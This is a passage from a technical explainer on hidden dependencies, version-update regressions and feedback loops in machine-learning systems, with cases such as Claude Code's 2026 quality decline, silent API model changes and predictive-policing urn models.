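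The choice of denominator can make regressions look more alarming. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) also studied the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, using one answer per question. On a hard multiple-choice test, the new model scored 2.1 points higher but missed 29.3% of the questions the old model had answered correctly. Those were 365 of the test's 3,000 questions, or 12%. On school mathematics, it missed only 2.6% of the questions the old model had answered correctly.

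Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they report, because the old model misses some questions that the new one answers correctly.

Upgrades also reveal entanglement between a model and its prompt. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance fell in 22.9% of the combinations of prompt and requirement. Large falls were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated. One GPT-4o update, for example, made the model 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim. The old prompt had worked partly because of the old model's default behavior. This makes it harder to choose a replacement, since a candidate may do badly only because the team tested it with a prompt written for its predecessor. *When Your LLM Reaches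 End-of-Life* (2026) reports this problem at a company that has to replace models about once a year.

### Modules, frozen copies and separate models

In the two-feature model, changing one feature does not affect the weight on the other if they are uncorrelated, so the claim that no inputs are ever independent is not literally true. Real features are usually correlated, but the correlation may be too weak to matter.

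*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) measured how strongly the parts of an agent interact by testing all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. With a small Llama model on questions that require several facts, tools alone scored 0.233 and all five components together scored 0.177. But a formula that gave each component a fixed contribution, regardless of which others were present, explained 92% of the variation between combinations. Adding terms for pairs of components made the formula's predictions worse on combinations that had not been used to fit it.

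The 92% is partly due to tools, which mattered far more than any other component, so the other components may still interact with one another. The contributions also changed with the model. Adding self-reflection to tools lowered the small Llama model's score by 0.072 and raised a larger one's by the same amount, while the choice of components hardly mattered with Claude Haiku 4.5. CACE is therefore best read as a warning to test for interactions, since they can be weak in one system and strong in another.

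Modular design limits interactions by restricting what passes between parts, but the restriction can also make a system less accurate. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split mathematics problems into four stages and compared stages that could see only the previous stage's output with stages that could also see the original problem. Hiding the problem lowered one model's accuracy by 40.5 percentage points. The loss depended heavily on what each stage passed on. It was smaller for all nine models when a stage that listed the quantities in a problem was told to include the relationships between them.

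Training the modules together can recover accuracy, but it may also break down the division between them. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao and Srinivasan (2026) trained a system in which one module was supposed to split a question into parts for another to solve. The first module learned to put the answer into the parts. When the researchers restricted it to splitting questions, 86% of the gain from training disappeared.

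Compatible interfaces do not guarantee compatible behaviour either. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes a method by Shen and colleagues for training a new image model whose numerical descriptions can be compared with the old model's, so that a company does not have to recompute its whole archive. When Yan and colleagues tried this method, negative flips barely changed, falling from 6.44% to 6.39%.

Freezing a component protects the parts that depend on it from changes, but only while the frozen version remains available. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed version of an input until engineers have checked the new one, but they warn that the fixed version may go stale and that several versions take more work to maintain. With a rented model, the provider decides how long a version remains available. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public code that had used models since retired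 by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and estimated that 82% of replacements came after the shutdown date. Not all of these applications had visibly failed, and only 40% of the late changes that coders confirmed as genuine were repairs to a live product. The typical change added six lines of code if the application used only prompts, but 693 if it relied on a fine-tuned model, because the tuning did not carry over.

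Separate models are the most complete form of isolation, and they work best when the problem divides naturally. If the television team trained its own model, changes to the phone model would no longer affect the television predictions. But the team would need enough television data, and it would have to discover the phone team's improvements independently. Isolation also ends when another part of the system combines the models' outputs. In the voting example, the better C would have done just as much damage if three different companies had built A, B and C.

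## Hidden dependencies

A *hidden dependency* exists when one part of a system relies on another and nobody has recorded or checks that reliance. It may be as simple as one program reading a number that another produces. It becomes dangerous when the people who change the number don't know that anyone else uses it. The correction cascade from phones to televisions, for example, would be a hidden dependency if the phone team didn't know the television team existed. Entanglement is a different problem, because it concerns how the effects of several parts combine. The two features in the simple video ranker were entangled, but engineers could see both in the same model.

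### Undeclared consumers and fixed thresholds

Sculley and colleagues use the term *undeclared consumer* for a system that uses a model's predictions without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. For example, the model may write its predictions to a log or a shared file, and an engineer on another team may start using them. Any change to the model, even an improvement, can then damage the other system. An undeclared consumer can also create a feedback loop that neither team knows about.

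Suppose a hospital's model estimates each patient's risk of a complication, but its scores are twice the true risk, capped at 1. Staff on one ward find the scores in a shared file and set up a rule that flags patients with scores above 0.6 for an extra examination. The rule works well because a score above 0.6 means a true risk above 0.3. The model's owners, who don't know about the rule, later correct the scores. The unchanged rule now flags only patients whose true risk is above 0.6.

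| True risk | Patients | Expected complications | Old score | Flag? | Corrected score | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 80 | 0.2 | No | 0.1 | No |
| 40% | 150 | 60 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.4 | No |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 1.0 | Yes | 0.7 | Yes |

The number of flags falls from 200 to 50, and the ward no longer examines the other 150 patients, about 60 of whom will have a complication. Most checks would not reveal this problem. The scores now match the true risks, and the model's AUROC stays the same because the correction does not reorder the patients. The flags also seem more accurate, since 70% of flagged patients now have a complication, up from 47.5%. To detect the problem, the ward would have to notice the fall in the number of flags or count complications among unflagged patients.

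Anyone who knew about the rule could easily fix it by changing 0.6 to 0.3. Sculley and colleagues note that people often set such thresholds by hand, for example to decide which emails are spam, and that a threshold may become wrong whenever the model is updated on new data. They suggest that software should learn the threshold from labelled examples held out of training. In the hospital, the software would look for the score that corresponds to a true risk of 30%.

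This works only if the software has recent outcomes, which may take weeks to arrive. Someone also has to record what the threshold is for. If the ward had chosen 0.6 because it could examine only 200 patients in every 1,000, the software should have flagged the 200 with the highest scores instead. That rule would have kept working after the correction without needing any outcomes.

### Unstable and underused inputs

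The team that receives a prediction may not know when the prediction will change. Sculley and colleagues call such an input *unstable*. An unstable input may come from a model that is regularly retrained, a table recalculated as data arrive, or a team that can update it at any time.

Suppose the ward had trained a model on the doubled scores instead of writing a rule. The model would have learned to halve them. After the correction it would have kept halving them, so its estimates would have been too low until the ward retrained it. Retraining fixes a model in this situation, but not a threshold that a person typed into a program.

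Other inputs are dangerous because they contribute so little that nobody thinks about them. Sculley and colleagues imagine a company that introduces new product numbers and keeps the old ones as a feature to ease the transition. New products get only a new number. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, although the model still relies on them for some older products.

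Underused inputs accumulate in several ways. Better features may make an old one redundant without anyone noticing. A team in a hurry may test a group of features together and keep them all, including the useless ones. Researchers may add a feature for a tiny gain in accuracy. When two features are correlated, training may give weight to the one with less causal effect on the outcome, and the model then fails if the correlation changes.

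An input can be unnecessary and still do a lot of damage when it fails. Suppose a model predicts a product's sales next week as

prediction = 0.5 · a + 0.5 · b

where *a* and *b* are two copies of last week's sales. If engineers delete *b* and retrain, the weight on *a* rises to 1 and the predictions are as good as before. But if *b* goes blank while the model is running and the software treats the blank as zero, every prediction falls by half.

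### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The decline of Claude Code shows that a company can miss hidden dependencies even when it tests its software extensively. The models had not changed, and Anthropic traced users' complaints to three changes in the software around them.

| Change | Start | End | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
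| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default reasoning effort in Claude Code. Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it acts, and at the high setting the program sometimes took so long that it seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. The company explained its decision in a message inside the program, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, so the company reversed the change. It had known that quality depended on effort, but had wrongly expected users to prefer the faster responses.

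The March 26 change concerned the cache, a temporary store that saves the service from processing the whole conversation again on each consecutive request. The service removes a conversation from the cache after a period of inactivity, so when someone returns to a long session, the service has to process it all again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), reprocessing a session of 900,000 tokens could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance. Anthropic wanted to reduce this usage by removing old reasoning once, but a bug removed it on every later turn.

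If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning from the current turn. The repeated deletions also kept later requests from matching the cache. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast, so the change probably raised their costs, although it was meant to save them money.

This coding error did harm through a hidden dependency. The agent relied on a record of its earlier reasoning to choose its next step, and no test checked that the record survived in a session that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's internal version handled queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

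The prompt change of April 16 was meant to make Opus 4.7, a wordy model, more concise. The new line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic knew it was restricting the agent's writing, but not that the quality of the agent's code depended on that writing. It discovered the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before the release. The drop appeared in one of these evaluations, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not report how many others it ran, and a large enough set will contain some drops by chance. Anthropic attributes the harm to this line in combination with other prompt changes, so the case involves entanglement as well as a hidden dependency.

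Anthropic says that more of its staff will now use the exact public version. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt change and keep testing the effect of individual lines. Instructions written for one model should apply only to that model. Anthropic will also test changes that might reduce quality for longer and release them gradually. It is giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. In a test on the faulty caching change, Opus 4.7 found the fault when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 missed it. These measures fit the causes well, but Anthropic published its account only days after the last repair, too early to show whether they work.

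Customers could not easily see any of this from outside. InfoQ quotes one who objected that Anthropic had changed the prompt without telling users, although it had published test results based on an older one. Others complained that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that users can see this only in the detailed logs. Customers' own session records were more useful. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's analysis, but the symptoms closely match the three causes.

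### Models that another company serves

A company that rents a model also depends on the provider's hardware and software, and even the provider may not know all the ways these depend on one another. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code involved and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Without the workaround, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

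A routine change can also worsen an existing fault. In August, a routing error started sending about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic on August 29, and the share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, which offered the same model, so the quality customers received depended partly on which service they used. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

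*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt by outside researchers to measure how often rented models change. They sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer models, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the first token of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers looked for much larger shifts. In over four months they found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, and none occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The providers they contacted did not confirm any changes. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a shift in these probabilities may not affect a particular application.

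Most endpoints do not reveal probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for prompts after which two next tokens are almost tied. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, which makes the change detectable from the output text alone. They checked 53 inexpensive endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One coincided with an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who had not read the changelog would have kept using the old model's name.

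A model name that includes a date offers more protection, but not a guarantee. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models how much to invest in a startup, varying the founder's name and university but not the pitch. Facchini sent identical prompts to the dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026, with 5,400 requests each time. Founders from elite universities got more money both times, but the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test.

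The evidence is clearer for Claude Fable 5.1, whose gap grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. This change did pass the strictest test. The service reported the same model name both times, so a log of model names would not have revealed it. But Facchini repeated the experiment only once for each model, and one repeat is too few to show how much results normally vary between runs.

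Providers make few promises about stability. None of the contracts that Facchini examined guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. OpenAI's documentation says that changes to its infrastructure a few times a year can alter the output of an unchanged model. OpenAI and Mistral both say they give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but in the two cases Facchini could check, each gave only three months.

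### Remedies and their costs

Access control is the most direct remedy for undeclared consumers. If other teams need permission to read a model's predictions, its owners know whom to warn before they change it. Sculley and colleagues recommend either access restrictions or strict service agreements. Access control delays every team that wants to use the predictions, including teams whose use is harmless. The list of permitted readers is also incomplete, because a team with permission may pass the predictions on, and it does not show what each reader relies on. The hospital model's owners might have known that the ward read their scores without knowing that it relied on the number 0.6.

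Dependency tracking records more. Engineers label each data source and feature, and a program checks that the labels are complete and traces every input back to its origin. Before deleting the old product numbers, for example, engineers could look up which models still used them. But somebody has to write the labels and keep them accurate, and the ward could not have learned from the label "risk score" that the scores were about to halve. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a prediction should carry information about the model that produced it and how to use it. A program could then refuse a score from a version it did not recognise, turning a silent error into a visible failure. This is usually better, but may be inconvenient if the failure happens at night.

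With versioned copies, the hospital could have published the corrected score under a new name and left the old one running until the ward had changed its rule. Each patient would have had two scores for a while, and staff might have confused them. Without access control or tracking, the owners could not have known when it was safe to switch off the old score.

Using a dated version of a rented model is a weaker form of this remedy because the provider still controls everything around the model. A company can get a true copy by running a model with public weights on its own computers, but it then has to pay for the hardware, maintain the software, and give up models whose weights are not public.

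Engineers can find underused inputs by removing one at a time, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it performs. Sculley and colleagues advise doing this regularly. A model with 200 features needs 200 rounds of training. In the sales example, each copy would look useless because removing it alone does no harm, but removing both would ruin the model. Testing every pair would take another 19,900 rounds, so it is more practical to delete one useless feature and then test the rest again. A feature that matters only in a few cases, as the old product numbers did, can also look useless because removing it barely changes average performance.

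Anthropic applied the same method to its prompt, which takes fewer resources because it requires no retraining. The method can also miss harmful lines there. If either of two lines is enough to make the agent worse, removing only one does not improve the agent.

None of these methods can stop a provider from changing a rented model. The customer can only test the model's behaviour. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write down what their application requires, such as valid output in a certain format, and test each kind of risk separately. If a new model fails, a "compatibility gate" blocks the update until someone reviews it. This works well when the customer can choose whether to upgrade. If the provider has already changed the model under the same name, the gate can only raise an alarm or switch to a fallback.

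The evidence for this proposal is thin. Chishti and colleagues tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models, with three to five runs of each. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. With so few runs, randomness could also explain it. They acknowledge that they set their pass marks by intuition, and that strict marks cause false alarms while lenient ones miss real declines.

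Separate tests are nevertheless a sensible precaution. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a change in behaviour that affected only some of the measured dimensions, so a single overall score would have missed it. A few hundred tokens of reasoning before the answer also hid most of the change. A customer that switches reasoning off to save money should therefore run its tests with reasoning off too.

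## Kinds of feedback loop and how to detect them

A machine-learning system can depend on its own earlier outputs, as when a video ranker trains on logs of the videos it selected. Such a feedback loop is causal, so a correlation over time is not enough to prove that one exists.

A system has a feedback loop if making different predictions today would change tomorrow's data. Today's predictions usually resemble tomorrow's even without a loop, because the same people and products come back. Retraining alone does not create a loop. A model that forecasts rain may retrain every night on the day's rainfall, but its forecasts do not change the rain. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, call this an open-loop system.

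Data often change for both reasons at once. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data at time t as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t

Here θ is the model in use, D(θ) is the part of the data that responds to the model, P_t is the part that changes for outside reasons, and α_t is P_t's share of the data. If a shop sells more toys in December, Christmas explains some of the rise and the shop's recommendations may explain the rest. We can't separate the two effects using the sales figures alone, because they contain only the total.

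### Direct and hidden loops

In a *direct loop*, a model influences which data it is trained on. The app search that ranks by past clicks is an example. Sculley and colleagues suggest making some choices at random, or keeping some data out of the model's influence.

In a *hidden loop*, two systems affect each other through the world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment firms whose trading models react to the same market, so that a bug in one model can change what the other buys.

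Suppose a video app promotes clips that people mention on a social network, and the network promotes topics that are popular on the app. Neither company's engineers could find this loop by reading only their own code. Suppose also that every 100 extra views lead to 20 extra mentions, and each mention leads to two more views the next day. A chance burst of 100 views then brings 40 more the next day, 16 the day after, and so on, for a total of about 167 including the original 100. If each mention led to five views, every round would be as large as the first and the burst would never die out.

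### Five places where a loop can act

Pagan and colleagues classify loops by the part of the process that a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | A person's actual characteristics | Recommended news changes a reader's political opinions |
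| Feature | The recorded facts about a person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | The data used to train or test the model | A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

An outcome loop closes only if the outcome returns to the system, for example as training data. One decision can start several loops. A loan can change a borrower's finances, credit score and chance of default, add a record to the training data, and affect who applies next. A remedy for one loop may not fix another. Approving some risky applicants at random would help the lender learn who repays, but it would not stop high interest rates from causing defaults.

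Pagan and colleagues call a loop *adversarial* when it arises because people deliberately adapt to the decisions. For example, if a college publishes its admission rule, applicants may study harder and become better prepared, which is an individual loop. They may instead practise only for the entrance test, which creates a feature loop in which the score becomes less informative because it rises without applicants being better prepared.

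Feedback loops can increase or reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. Users left if the model predicted they had too little interest in an item to recommend it to them. Group 2 was less interested on average, and newcomers were more likely to come from whichever group was larger. After 10,000 steps, group 2 had shrunk from 504 users to 89. In another simulation, the records initially understated group 2's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks corrected the records, and the bias had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps. Both results depend on the rules chosen for the simulations, so they show that these effects are possible but not how common they are.

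### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A *self-fulfilling* prediction makes the predicted result more likely, as when a lender expects a default and charges an interest rate that helps cause it. A *self-negating* prediction makes the result less likely. For instance, a forecast of heavy traffic may send enough drivers elsewhere to keep the road clear. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each: a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw treatment, and a forecast of readmission that leads to preventive care.

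This distinction affects how accurate a model appears. The harm caused by the lender's forecast helps make it look correct, and the traffic forecast looks wrong because it was useful.

The terms "positive" and "negative" feedback are less clear. In engineering, positive feedback amplifies a change and negative feedback dampens it, but some writers on machine learning use the words to mean good and bad. Amplification does not always run out of control. In the earlier example, the burst of views grew from 100 to 167 and then stopped.

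### Predictive policing as an urn

Some police departments use software to predict where crime will happen and send patrols there. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this process as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, and the urn starts with a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day has three steps:

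1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

Each day, the officer can discover crimes only in the neighbourhood they visit. If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the chance that the next new ball is red equals the current share of red balls. Nothing pulls the shares back towards 50%, so early chance differences persist. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, the red share will probably settle within ten points of 60%, even though the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate.

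Now suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of discovering a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. If b is the share of black balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is

0.11 · b / (0.11 · b + 0.10 · (1 − b))

This is 52.4% when b is 50%, 62.3% when b is 60%, and 90.8% when b is 90%. It is always above the current share, so the share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, although a split in proportion to crime would give B only 52.4%.

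The proof concerns the long run, and the shift can be extremely slow. If this urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B's share typically reaches 60% after about 14,000 discovered crimes and 90% only after more than three trillion. Larger differences between neighbourhoods speed this up, and so does discarding old records, because new discoveries then keep their weight. Ensign and colleagues simulated both changes, using estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland (3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day) and giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first area, although it had only 56.7% of the estimated incidents.

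Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they can come from places without patrols. If reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as crimes that patrols discover, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the first Oakland area 59.9% of patrols in the long run, only about three percentage points too many.

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new record only if the two balls have different colours. Suppose both neighbourhoods have a 10% crime rate, but B gets 900 of 1,000 visits. The officer discovers about 90 crimes in B and 10 in A. The rule keeps 10% of the records from B and 90% of those from A, which leaves nine from each. The records added to the urn now match the true ratio, but the rule discards 82 of the 100. Giving each record less weight the more often its neighbourhood is visited would have a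 similar effect without discarding any. Neither method helps with a neighbourhood that police never visit, because it has no records to keep or reweight.

The correction also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial prediction program. It filtered the program's input data without changing the program. The predictions remained noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

### What is known about actual policing

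The proof assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate, that their presence does not deter it, and that residents' reports are accurate. These assumptions may fail in a real city. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might not work if discoveries and reports do not track actual crime. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, areas where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots than they should have, even though the data contained no police discoveries.

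The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, and a random draw decided whether an algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the chosen areas were roughly twice as high on algorithm days, but more crimes also took place there, so arrests per crime were similar or lower.

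This trial does not refute the urn model. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car crime, not from arrests, so it avoided the most dangerous part of the loop. The two kinds of day also alternated at random within the same divisions, so if patrols had slowly distorted the crime records, the maps would have been affected on both kinds of day. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* adds that several of the researchers behind an earlier study of the software, which included trials in Los Angeles, had a financial stake in PredPol.

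Older policing methods can also create feedback loops. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive policing with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with high past crime rates, over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. Both developed biases through feedback. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, contrary to earlier findings for Oakland, so the direction of a loop depends on local data. Nobody has yet measured a runaway loop in a working police department.

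### A sleep reminder that increased viewing

The evidence from recommenders is stronger because companies can run experiments on many users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for one week, the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep, but only for a randomly chosen group of users.

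During that week, late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% compared with other users, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Part of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. Its data contained little evidence of this demand, because people cannot respond to videos they never see. Users' responses during the campaign provided that evidence, and the recommender then showed them more related videos.

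Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the increase. The recommender's share of it is less certain, since users might also have formed a habit. Luo and colleagues support their explanation with logs showing that the mix of videos in people's feeds changed after the campaign. They argue that the recommender matched videos to users' tastes better than before, which defeated the campaign's purpose of getting people to bed.

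### Detecting a loop with added noise

The sleep campaign revealed a loop by accident. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose a deliberate test. They define feedback for case i as a difference between two *potential outcomes*, results that would follow from different actions:

feedback = ŷᵢ(t+1)[ŷᵢ(t)] − ŷᵢ(t+1)[∅]

The first term is the prediction at time t+1 if the system published its prediction at time t. The second is the prediction at time t+1 if it had published nothing. Nobody can observe both for the same case. Switching the system off for some cases would allow a comparison, but other software may depend on its predictions. Wager and colleagues change the predictions slightly instead:

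1. Calculate the prediction for each case and draw a small random number, the noise.
2. Use the prediction plus the noise in the live system.
3. Record the system's next prediction for the same case, before adding any new noise.
4. Fit a line that relates these later predictions to the earlier noise.

The noise comes from a random-number generator, so it is unrelated to seasons, trends or the case itself. It can affect a later prediction only through the system's effect on its surroundings, so a slope further from zero than chance would explain is evidence of a loop. If adding 0.1 today raises tomorrow's prediction by 0.02 on average, the slope is 0.2.

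The uncertainty in the slope is roughly

standard error = s / (σ · √n)

where s is the natural spread of the later predictions, σ is the spread of the noise and n is the number of cases. With s = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and 100,000 cases, the standard error is 0.016, so a slope of 0.2 would be obvious. With 1,000 cases it is 0.16, and the same slope could easily be chance. Engineers can reduce the uncertainty by first subtracting the later prediction they would expect from today's prediction. They can also fit a curve if feedback is stronger at some levels of the prediction than at others.

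Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier in a search engine that was about to be connected to other predictive systems. They took about 100,000 records from past logs, used half to fit the classifier, and inserted artificial feedback into the rest with about six rules. One type of rule raised a feature in the next period if that feature was high and the current prediction was positive. With noise of σ = 0.1 over five simulated periods, the method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke one of its assumptions. The pilot shows that the method can find a loop of known shape in realistic data, but it did not look for one in live traffic.

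The method detects only effects that return to the same case. It would miss the sampling loop in the voice assistant, because the system makes no later predictions for people who leave. It can also miss a model loop, since Wager and colleagues treat the model as fixed. If engineers retrain one shared model on everyone's data, noise in one person's prediction slightly changes the model for everybody, so comparing people with different noise will not reveal the loop. To detect it, engineers could train separate models on separate groups of users, or collect outcomes for some cases chosen at random.

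### Separating self-caused drift from outside drift

Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm when data change, whatever the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard, a method designed to detect only *performative drift*, which a model's own predictions cause. CheckerBoard temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern and then reverses that pattern.

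Suppose a lender approves only low earners for the first 1,000 applications and only high earners for the next 1,000. If approval attracts similar applicants, the share of low earners among applicants will rise and then fall. If a recession is bringing in more low earners, their share will keep rising after the switch.

| Applications | Approved | Low earners' share if approval attracts applicants | Low earners' share in a recession |
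|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | Low earners | 50% → 56% | 50% → 53% |
| 1,001–2,000 | High earners | 56% → 50% | 53% → 56% |

CheckerBoard repeats such trials many times. It compares the first and last cases in each trial, then tests whether the changes depend on which prediction a group received.

In simulations with 100,000 cases per run, the method detected strong performative drift reliably and usually ignored outside drift. It still raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without performative drift, far more than the 1% the significance level might suggest. It worked well on loan and drinking-water data with artificially inserted drift, but failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent.

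The same study tested two ordinary drift detectors. ADWIN, which monitors the inputs, often detected performative drift but could not distinguish it from drift with outside causes. DDM, which monitors the error rate, never detected performative drift. The loops in these simulations were self-fulfilling and could make the model more accurate, so the error rate did not rise.

A feedback loop is also hard to detect once the model and its data have reached equilibrium, because the data stop changing even though they would be different without the model. CheckerBoard therefore worked less well when the existing model kept making many of the predictions.

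CheckerBoard is hard to use mainly because it requires deliberate mistakes. A video service can show some people a worse selection for an hour, but a hospital cannot deliberately give some patients worse treatment. Gower-Winter and colleagues also had no real data with a known loop to test it on. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) presents a generator of simulated data that lets researchers choose the cause of each drift. This makes detectors easier to compare, but a detector that works on simulated data may still fail on a real loop.

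### Slow loops and loops through other companies

Suppose recommendations change people's tastes over three months. A test that compares one day's noise with the next day's predictions would find almost nothing, because a single day has very little effect. Engineers could instead give each viewer a small random adjustment and keep it fixed for months, so that its effects add up. The test would then take as long as the loop, and some viewers would get slightly worse recommendations throughout.

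Longer trials help CheckerBoard too, but they leave more time for outside events to interfere. If the recession ends just as the lender reverses its pattern, the data will look as if approvals had caused the change. Comparing randomly chosen groups over the same months avoids this problem, because the recession affects them all.

A trend over time is not enough to prove a slow loop. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, regularly retraining the recommenders. Simulated users who followed recommendations more often could finish with more varied choices than those who followed them less. But each user's choices became less varied over time, however often they followed recommendations. They conclude that the apparent gain in variety is an illusion. The recommenders may not have caused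 all of the decline, however, because the simulated users' own choices also favoured popular items and items they had chosen before.

The noise method can detect a loop that runs through another company's system without that company's help or any knowledge of its software. In the earlier example, the video app could add noise to each clip's ranking score and check whether the clip's later scores changed. A clear slope would prove that a loop existed, but not that it ran through the social network. To test that, the app could remove the "share" button from a random selection of clips and check whether the slope became smaller for them.

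This approach fails if the other system responds only to totals or averages. Suppose a rival shop sets its prices according to the first shop's average price. Random changes to individual prices would largely cancel out, so the rival would barely react. The first shop would instead have to raise or lower all its prices together in randomly chosen cities, and a few dozen cities would give a much less precise answer than 100,000 separate products.

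## What repeated retraining does to a model

Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy for drift. But if the model helped produce those data, the retrained model will change the data again, and engineers will soon have a reason to retrain again. Some researchers have proved that this cycle ends with a model that no longer changes, though that model can still be a bad one. Others have found that the cycle magnifies biases or ruins the model. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in their assumptions.

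### Performativity and the distribution map

*Performativity* is the effect of a deployed prediction on the data or outcome it is about. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is a sentence that performs an action, such as "I promise" (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

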